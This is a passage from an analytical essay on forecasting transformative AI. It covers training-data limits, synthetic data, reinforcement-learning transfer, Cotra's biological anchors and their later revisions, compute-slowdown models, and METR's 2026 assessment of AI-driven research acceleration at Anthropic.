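| Undertrained | 5 | 410 trillion |
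| Standard | 20 | 820 trillion |
| Overtrained | 100 | 1,800 trillion |
| Sparse, using a tenth of its parameters at a time | 20 | 2,600 trillion |

Developers often overtrain, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. At 100 tokens per parameter, the text available in 2030 would support only about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP of training. Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, may also need more data for the same compute, though Epoch AI cautions that researchers poorly understand the best ratio of tokens to parameters for these models.

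A developer who runs out of data can still train a larger model on the same text, but each extra unit of compute then improves the model less. Epoch AI calculates that developers could undertrain by a factor of up to 3,000 before the rate of improvement fell to a tenth of normal, if the fitted formula holds that far. Running out of data would therefore slow progress gradually rather than stop it, at least in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

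### How the forecasts have fared

The 2022 version of Villalobos and colleagues' paper forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026, according to Fortune (2024). The 2024 revision forecast a later date, partly because developers had learned to get more out of the data they had. It compares the stock of text with two projections of demand, one extending the growth of past datasets and the other deriving D from expected compute with the formula above. In these projections, demand overtakes supply between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, or about a year earlier if developers overtrain fivefold.

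Published datasets have grown more slowly than this. At the paper's growth rate, the largest would have grown from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to nearly 60 trillion in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, gives a figure of just over 32 trillion. Other developers may have larger, undisclosed datasets.

One reason may be that developers found another way to improve their models. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months the company's gains came from later stages of training. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that scarce text held back progress in 2025 but that the new methods made up for it.

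### Text written by AI

Developers can use AI models to write training text in almost any quantity. The best-known risk is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the variety of human writing.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to find out which kinds of synthetic text help. They had an existing model either rewrite web pages or write new textbook chapters, then mixed the results with ordinary web text. Given enough data, models trained on a mixture with one-third rewritten pages reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten pages brought no gain, and training only on textbooks gave much worse results. Mixtures containing textbooks also showed patterns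 that the theory of model collapse predicts. The web text used for comparison was unfiltered, so some of the speed-up may come from cleaning that developers already do.

Developers who run short of data need to know how far they can stretch a fixed amount of human text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. Their baseline already made the best use of repeated passes over the text. Adding 32 rewritten versions of each document improved on this baseline as much as having 1.48 times as much real text would, and further versions seemed unlikely to help much. Inserting AI-written explanations between the parts of each document worked better, matching the effect of 1.80 times as much real text.

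By the formula above, 1.8 times as much data supports 3.2 times as much compute. With compute growing fourfold a year, that would postpone a shortage by about ten months. The gain might be smaller for frontier models, because the model that did the rewriting had been trained on far more text than the models it helped to train. However, the researchers' tests suggest that this difference doesn't explain the whole gain.

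Rewriting low-quality web pages may be more useful than rewriting good ones many times. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that rewritten low-quality pages gave competitive results when mixed with good human text. Since filters discard most of the web, rewriting the discarded pages could considerably increase the stock of usable data.

Generating synthetic text also takes compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating good enough data for a model ten times the scale of its predecessor would take about as much compute as training the new model. On that estimate, a shortage of text would roughly double the compute needed, which is equivalent to about six months of growth in training compute.

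### Tasks with answers a computer can check

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces whatever led to the correct ones. This takes very little human data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 needed tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers, and generated trillions of tokens while practicing on them.

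The method works well in mathematics and programming, but most work has no answer key. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested how far the gains carry over. They trained copies of a model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward:

| Training | Maths test (MATH500) | Open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|
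| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Maths problems, marked by a program | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Chat prompts, marked by a model of human preferences | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on maths improved conversation only about half as much as training on conversation did. More checkable questions did not make up the difference, since another team's model scored only 30.3% after training on 46 times as many. A source of judgement about open-ended answers did help, and that judgement originally came from people. Conversation is also an easy case, because someone can judge a chat reply in a minute, whereas judging a research strategy might take years.

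Transfer was weaker still for agents, which act over many steps. Developers train them in environments, which are simulated settings, such as a shopping website, where a model takes actions and receives a score. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small models in one of five environments and tested them in all five. A model that practised household tasks improved from 13% to 92% on them but gained an average of only 5 points in the other four environments. Across all the models, scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the training environment, while the average change in the other four ranged from a 3-point loss to a 7-point gain.

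A wider variety of training tasks seems to help. Xi and colleagues got better all-round results by mixing environments. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model improved more on maths tests after training on 20,000 synthetic programming problems of four types than after training on 25,000 real contest problems. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns, with a larger gain from increasing the number of environments from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so this is weak evidence of a ceiling.

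How well training carries over to other subjects also depends on the training subject. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates bounds on performance in subjects other than the one used for training, and finds an improvement in nine of twelve pairs of training and test subjects. Training on mathematics carried over best, while training on database queries slightly worsened the result for mathematics.

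All these experiments used small models, and frontier models may transfer skills better. Still, leading companies behave as if they need practice material for each field. willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to focused data collection. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year.

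Money may not buy good RL environments quickly. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task over its lifetime, so it makes sense to pay for good tasks. Mechanize sells such tasks, but its reasoning holds if the compute figure is right. Finding people to design the tasks is harder. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for AI developers, said in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that the work depends on scarce experts and that rushing it produces "slop".

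Developers get another kind of feedback from seeing where their products fail on users' real work. According to a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), the hard part is turning those failures into the next training environment. A user may abandon a bad answer without explaining what was wrong, or discover the mistake months later.

### Whether data is now the main limit

Forethought distinguishes between the quantity of data, its quality and its coverage, meaning whether the data includes a skill at all. Forecasts about web text concern quantity, while a shortage of feedback on long, messy tasks is mostly a problem of coverage. For example, the web has plenty of finished business plans but few records of the discarded drafts or of which decisions worked.

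Text does not seem to be the main limit now. Known datasets are far smaller than the stock of text, which fits METR's finding of no clear bottleneck at Anthropic. By 2030, text could limit pre-training about as much as chips and power do, or more if developers overtrain heavily. Rewriting existing text and training on images would ease this limit somewhat.

The argument that feedback will hold AI back is stronger. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that AI research itself depends on many skills learned through experience, such as choosing experiments and running huge clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done, so a more efficient learning method couldn't extract it from existing data. Reed thinks that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their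 work, collecting enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to use them would fail. Such delays could add up to several years. The weak transfer between environments supports this view, because it suggests that developers will need separate practice material for each kind of work.

Forethought replies that once AI systems can do AI research, they could design a learning algorithm that needs as few examples as a person does. A teenager, for instance, learns to drive in about 20 hours. Forethought accepts that trained models transfer poorly but argues that learning algorithms transfer well, since AlphaZero's algorithm worked for both chess and Go, and the design behind today's language models also works for images and sound. With a better algorithm, companies could collect enough data for other jobs in a few months. Data shortages might make each round of improvement take 50%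 longer, but each round could still be faster than the last.

This reply depends on AI research being automated first, and Forethought concedes that a lack of data could delay that step. Human learning shows that a much more efficient algorithm is possible, but it doesn't show how soon anyone will find one. Reed's objection is weakest when applied to AI research, because AI companies can record their own researchers and test many ideas within days, whereas they have no such access to hospitals, courts or building sites.

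The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has moved towards the faster view. His *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argued that developers can't automate even one job by training a fixed set of skills into a model, because the work changes from day to day. In November 2026, his *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* predicted that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is good evidence of what AI can do when answers can be checked, but much weaker evidence about other work.

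A shortage of feedback is therefore more likely to lengthen the gap between a Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI than to delay the Superhuman AI Researcher for long. The gap would probably be short if AI agents could learn unfamiliar jobs from a few dozen examples, but it could last years if each job needed its own set of training environments.

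## Turning compute and algorithmic progress into a date

An estimate of how much compute will exist gives no date until someone also estimates how much transformative AI needs. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) took the human brain as evidence that some finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence, and asked when developers could afford a comparable amount. The calculation has three steps:

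1. Estimate the compute needed to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020.
2. Project the effective compute that the best-funded developer could buy each year.
3. Find the year in which the second quantity reaches the first.

### How much compute the brain suggests

Cotra's central estimate is that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The amount of computation that went into "training" the brain depends on what counts as training, so Cotra used six answers, called anchors, and gave each a weight.

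The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 10⁹ seconds, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3. Cotra thought this was far too low and raised it roughly a thousandfold, for two reasons. GPT-3 had already been trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and a brief comparison of technologies with their natural counterparts had found that the technologies typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make.

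The evolution anchor is an estimate of the total computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, with 10⁴ operations a second, and that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. Over a period of 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The other four anchors start from the size of the model. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would perform 10¹⁶ operations per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. This is ten times the brain's figure, in case engineers design less efficiently than evolution did. Then:

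training compute = operations per subjective second × effective horizon × number of examples

The effective horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be months or years for running a research project. The number of training examples needed rises with the number of parameters. Cotra put the parameter count at about 3 × 10¹⁴ for a network of this size. With a horizon of 30 seconds and one example per parameter, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² FLOP.

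The table shows Cotra's weights, with the medians from Epoch AI's summary.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns about as efficiently as a child, with a large allowance | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, long horizon | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
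| Long horizon | Feedback after weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | AI training is no more efficient than natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than evolution used | – | 10% |

Cotra gave the medium horizon the most weight, expecting the most valuable skills to need more than a few minutes of feedback but researchers to find ways to avoid waiting months for it. Cotra also gave less probability to amounts of compute that companies could already afford, since one of them would probably have trained a transformative model already if that much were enough. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of the anchors was high enough.

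### What developers could afford

Three trends determine the effective compute of the largest training run. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that:

- better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years;
- the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million);
- spending on the largest run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

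A quantity that doubles every 2.5 years grows by a factor of 2^(1/2.5), or about 1.32, each year. If algorithms also improve at that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41, or about 2.5, each year.

Combining this growth with the weighted anchors gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

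### An illustration with one gap

The full model repeats the calculation for many possible requirements, but a single case shows how it behaves. If growth is steady:

years = orders of magnitude to cross ÷ log₁₀(annual growth)

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective by a co-author of *AI 2027*, describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP to 3 × 10³⁵. At 3.6-fold annual growth, or 0.556 orders of magnitude a year, closing the gap takes about 22 years. At 10.7-fold growth, or 1.029 orders of magnitude a year, it takes about 12. Counting from 2020, the dates are 2042 and 2032. These are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody knows the size of the gap and growth will not stay steady.

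Alexander gives 10.7 as the actual growth rate and 3.6 as the rate Cotra expected. The 3.6 looks like a mistake, since the same article also uses it for the actual growth in physical compute alone. Cotra's own trends multiply to about 2.5, and at that rate the gap would take 31 years to close, until 2051.

Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are five orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 13 years to cover at Cotra's growth rate but only five at 10.7-fold annual growth.

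### How the forecast has fared

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra's own median moved to 2040 in August 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI's contribution to its own development. In his version, AI that can do part of the world's research speeds up progress in chips and algorithms, and its usefulness attracts more investment. Alexander reports that this extension brought the model's median forward from 2053 to 2043.

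In 2025, John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against newer data from Epoch AI. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute but didn't account for training runs getting longer. Their main error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when the measured rate was about 200%, a tripling each year. With the newer figures, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030.

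Crox changed more than the growth rates, however. Davidson had assumed that full automation would take 10³⁶ FLOP of effective compute, measured against the algorithms of 2022. Crox judged that the best models of late 2024, at about 10²⁷, could already do around 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and so lowered the requirement to 2 × 10³². Running the model with each change separately gave these dates for full automation:

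| Inputs | Date |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's final estimate of 2030 also allows for growth to slow, so faster algorithmic progress explains only part of the move from 2040. The lower requirement had the larger effect on its own. It rests on a guess about how much research AI could do in 2024, which is much harder to measure than spending or chip prices.

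Cotra's error on algorithms came mostly from relying on one study, *AI and Efficiency*, which found that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two to three years, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on the broad abilities of a transformative model. Alexander says later research suggested instead that progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and that 2012-level image recognition had become an easy task. Even the unadjusted trend would have been too slow, at 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched of the model's four main components.

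The threefold figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's measure of "algorithmic progress" includes gains from better data as well as from better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tries to attribute the gains to particular inventions. It credits sparse models with a two- to threefold gain, and cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that five other well-known changes to model design and training together gave less than 1.5-fold. Even with another factor of two for tricks that the study missed, the total is about ninefold, which is two years of progress at the threefold rate. If the measured rate is right, much of it must come from other sources, probably including better training data. A forecaster who uses the threefold rate should therefore not add a separate gain for better data.

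### What the calculation leaves out

Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra wrote the report. He says in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method "acts as if" compute were the only major blocker, and that it probably isn't. Developers also need researchers, experiments and, above all, a way to give the model a huge number of attempts at the tasks that matter. The shortage of feedback on long, messy work is a problem of this kind.

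The model's output therefore assumes that there are no wars or new laws, and also that nothing except compute is scarce. Karnofsky notes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that Cotra's report describes its own estimates as probably too aggressive for the next few years and too conservative more than fifty years out.

Karnofsky used the report to set limits on reasonable opinion rather than pick a year. He argued that by 2060, compute would be so plentiful that researchers would have had the means and decades to solve other problems, so a probability of transformative AI below 25% or above 75% would be hard to defend. For 2036, the defensible range was 10% to 50%. Faster growth would make compute plentiful sooner, which strengthens the first part of this argument, but it would also leave fewer years to solve the other problems, so a forecaster can't just shift Karnofsky's probabilities twenty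 years earlier.

The framework can handle a bottleneck other than compute if the forecaster changes the inputs. A comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's announcement of the report, suggests that someone who thinks data is the bottleneck should raise the requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. This works in principle, but the forecaster needs to know how fast useful feedback is growing, and nobody has measured that as carefully as Epoch AI has measured compute.

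Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, rejected the method altogether. In Alexander's summary, Yudkowsky objected that the anchors had little to do with how much compute AI would need, and that a new approach to AI would probably make the calculation irrelevant, much as no amount of extrapolation would have produced an aeroplane in 1900. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that the report was a tool for informing a forecast and did not claim to be a complete one.

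In Alexander's judgement, no such new approach had appeared by February 2026. The closest candidate was models that reason at length before answering, which arrived around 2024, but Alexander considers them too small a change to count. That may be slightly generous to Cotra, because OpenAI achieved much of its later progress without changing the base model, which fits poorly with a picture of one ever-larger training run. But Yudkowsky had also argued that the date would be earlier than 2050 either way, because deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better first, and on present evidence that was the better forecast.

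The first objection, about the anchors, is harder to judge. Alexander argues that AI progress has already ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because models can do tasks that take people seconds or even hours without having transformed the world. But he confuses the length of a task with Cotra's effective horizon, which is about how soon training provides feedback. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word and can now work for hours is, if anything, evidence for the short-horizon anchor, though not decisive evidence, since developers also train on longer tasks. The evidence against the lifetime anchor is stronger. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which comes to about 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute after five years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year since 2020. That is ten times the lifetime anchor's median.

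The blogger Nostalgebraist made a more limited criticism, that the elaborate model mainly restated an assumption that Moore's Law, the long fall in the price of computing, would continue. Alexander replies that Moore's Law was only one of many background assumptions and has not mattered much so far. It would matter more for later dates, because once spending reaches its cap of 1% of GDP, nearly all further growth has to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms. Nostalgebraist also pointed out in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image recognition, and this turned out to be the model's weakest point.

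### Finding the input that moves the date

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time across its plausible range and recording how much the answer changes. Hadshar provides alternative inputs from a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, answered questions similar to those in Cotra's model. They expected prices to halve every 4.1 years, spending to double every 8.4 years and algorithms to double in efficiency every 1.6 years. The table starts from Cotra's trends, applies each of these rates to the twelve-order gap, and also varies the requirement.

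| Change to Cotra's inputs | Annual growth | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 31 |
| Prices halve every 4.1 years | 2.2 | 35 |
| Spending doubles every 8.4 years | 1.9 | 43 |
| Algorithms double in efficiency every 1.6 years | 2.9 | 26 |
| Algorithms triple in efficiency every year | 5.6 | 16 |
| Requirement of 10³² FLOP (short horizon) | 2.5 | 22 |
| Requirement of 10³⁷ FLOP (long horizon) | 2.5 | 35 |

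Spending has the largest effect of the three tournament inputs here, as Hadshar also found with the full model, where the superforecasters' inputs together moved the median from 2050 to about 2090. Those inputs were worse in at least one respect, because the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and by 2023 Epoch AI's estimates had already shown that to be too low. The superforecasters' own forecasts were later still, with a chance of under 4% by 2070, so most of them presumably would not have accepted the model.

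Cotra examined which inputs mattered and gave readers a spreadsheet to try their own values, but tested too narrow a range for algorithmic progress. Varying the halving time for algorithms between two and three years changes the answer only from about 28 years to 32, which makes algorithmic progress look unimportant. At the threefold rate measured later, the answer is 16 years. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identified this problem in 2022. Alexander reports that Hobbhahn considered the model overconfident because it treated price trends and algorithmic efficiency as fixed values instead of giving each a spread of possible values. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

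Forecasters should therefore test the widest range for the inputs they have studied least, even if those inputs seem to matter little over a narrow range. They should also change some inputs together. A boom in AI investment, for instance, would raise spending on training runs and pay for more research on algorithms, so forecasters could underestimate both trends at once. Epoch AI's interactive model makes such tests easy because users can adjust investment, chip prices, algorithmic progress and the compute requirement. It replaces the biological anchors with an estimate from scaling laws, the measured relationships between an AI model's compute and its performance.

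The same calculation can start from Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025 and trained with about 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute. With growth of 10.7-fold a year, the largest run would reach the short-horizon median in 2028, the medium-horizon median in late 2030 and the long-horizon median in 2033. If algorithms had improved only 1.5-fold a year since 2020 and continued at that rate, the medium-horizon date would move to late 2034. Uncertainty about the compute requirement and uncertainty about algorithmic progress now each shift the date by about four or five years, so better evidence on either would help a forecaster about equally.

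## Adjusting the date for slower compute growth and for AI that speeds up research

The dates calculated from Grok 4 are based on compute growing and algorithms improving at their past rates. Compute growth will probably slow around the end of the decade, when the largest developers can no longer take a much bigger share of the world's chips, and this would make the date later. AI systems may also do enough of the research to make algorithms improve faster, which would make the date earlier. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether AI research is limited more by compute or by the number of researchers.

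### A model in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out how much a slowdown would delay longer time horizons. They start by assuming that time horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the gain from algorithmic progress and F is an unknown function. For the growth of A they borrow a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate:

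yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate, which is proportional to A^(−β) × E^λ. As A rises, the first term shrinks, so growth stays steady only if E rises fast enough to compensate. That happens when:

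growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Algorithms therefore keep improving at a steady rate only while experimental compute keeps growing.

The next step uses the historical record. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew at a steady rate. Within the model, both can be true only if F is a power law, meaning that a tenfold increase in effective compute always multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. If developers also keep splitting their compute between experiments and training in the same proportion, then:

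growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the exponent of the power law. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.454, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI puts λ ÷ β at about 0.95, so the multiplier is 0.454 × 1.95, or 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon grows by a factor of 4^0.89, or 3.4, each year and doubles about every seven months. Growth rates in this formula are logarithmic, so halving compute growth means going from fourfold to twofold a year, which lengthens the doubling time to about fourteen months.

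The researchers tested the power law on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in size, so if the power law holds, a graph of time horizon against compute should be a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained most of the variation across both families, with an R² of 0.906 (1 is a perfect fit). The largest models fell slightly below the line. Meta had trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, which was too little for the largest model. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

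This is moderate support for the model. It comes from two families over about four orders of magnitude of compute, and the researchers inferred many of the time horizons from benchmark scores. The same data imply that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year. That is close to the threefold rate Epoch AI measured, but the 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so the agreement is weak evidence.

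Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which stays near the historical trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, it would reach that horizon seven years later than on the old trend. Longer tasks and higher reliability both take more compute, so more of the growth they need falls in the slow years. If the slight bend in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays would be longer. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability, for example, would come seven years late instead of two.

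All of this assumes that research labour, human or AI, is not the bottleneck. The model therefore excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without any increase in compute. The researchers say their forecast would stop applying once such a process began.

They also added human labour, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Leaving out human researchers therefore makes little difference, but AI labour could grow much faster than a company's staff. If people and AI together did ten times as much research work each year as the year before, time horizons would grow slightly faster under the same formula with twofold compute growth than they did with fourfold growth and ordinary hiring. That is only possible if labour can keep making up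 for missing compute, which is disputed.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on AI's contribution to research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys, headcounts, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models.

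The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

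The estimate is sensitive to the method. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny lists two explanations from METR for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Outsiders can't easily check the result, because it depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would be consistent with ordinary progress apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

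Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for more than the benchmark trend.

Anthropic has partly accepted the conclusion. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress, observed or expected, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had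 observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

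If AI did cause most of the acceleration, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra supposes that better software and more training compute used to contribute equally to progress. If compute kept to its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, because 1 + 1 would have to become 3 + 1. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

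Improving software takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that the speed-up would take ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar gain from AI, of about twelvefold, which is some support, though people may well overestimate how much a tool helps them.

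Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI deserves less than half the credit. Once AI had made its researchers faster, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If compute stays on its old path, tripling the pace of software progress takes 7.4 times as much labour. If the company also triples its R&D compute relative to that path, three times as much labour is enough. METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve this objection, since experiments use compute too. But the size of the correction depends on how much compute Anthropic actually added, which an incentive alone doesn't establish.

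In the slowdown model, the effect of slower compute growth depends on how much of the research acceleration comes from AI labour and how much from extra experiments. Chip shortages would do little to stop the acceleration if AI labour produced almost all of it, but slower compute growth would take away much of the gain if extra experiments produced half.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling driven by labour rules out the strongest bottleneck views, on which extra labour hardly helps unless compute speeds up too. He assumes that only labour had accelerated, so his argument is weaker if Tadepalli is right. He also thinks that compute may become a bottleneck later and that some new algorithms may only work in larger training runs. He has therefore become much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress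 will then keep accelerating without more compute. Even without that continued acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts in 2026

In January 2026, before Kokotajlo cut his requirement for an Automated Coder, his median date for AGI was December 2030. By August, he had the shortest timelines in the group and gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Lifland and colleagues report that by November the whole group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, with a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. These forecasts are for slightly different milestones, but they clearly moved earlier. The METR report was the largest reason for the last change.

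The group calculates that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This is roughly what METR's figures imply, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Its own model had not expected this. Even the version with Kokotajlo's inputs had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

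| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
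| Davidson's simple model, if a software-only singularity happens | during 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence because they share much of their data, and most of that data comes from one company. The earliest date also comes from an awkward procedure. After its model badly failed to predict the observed outcome, the project kept the few simulated runs that matched that outcome and used them to forecast. If the model failed because of a flaw in its design, those runs may have the same flaw. Requiring them also to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 gave later dates. Lifland and colleagues call their search for the cause of the error highly preliminary.

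The result also depends on which METR estimate is used. If the acceleration was 1.4-fold, as in the analysis of all developers, and AI caused only half of it, AI made progress only 1.2 times as fast. That would give much less reason to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

### Evidence for a longer wait

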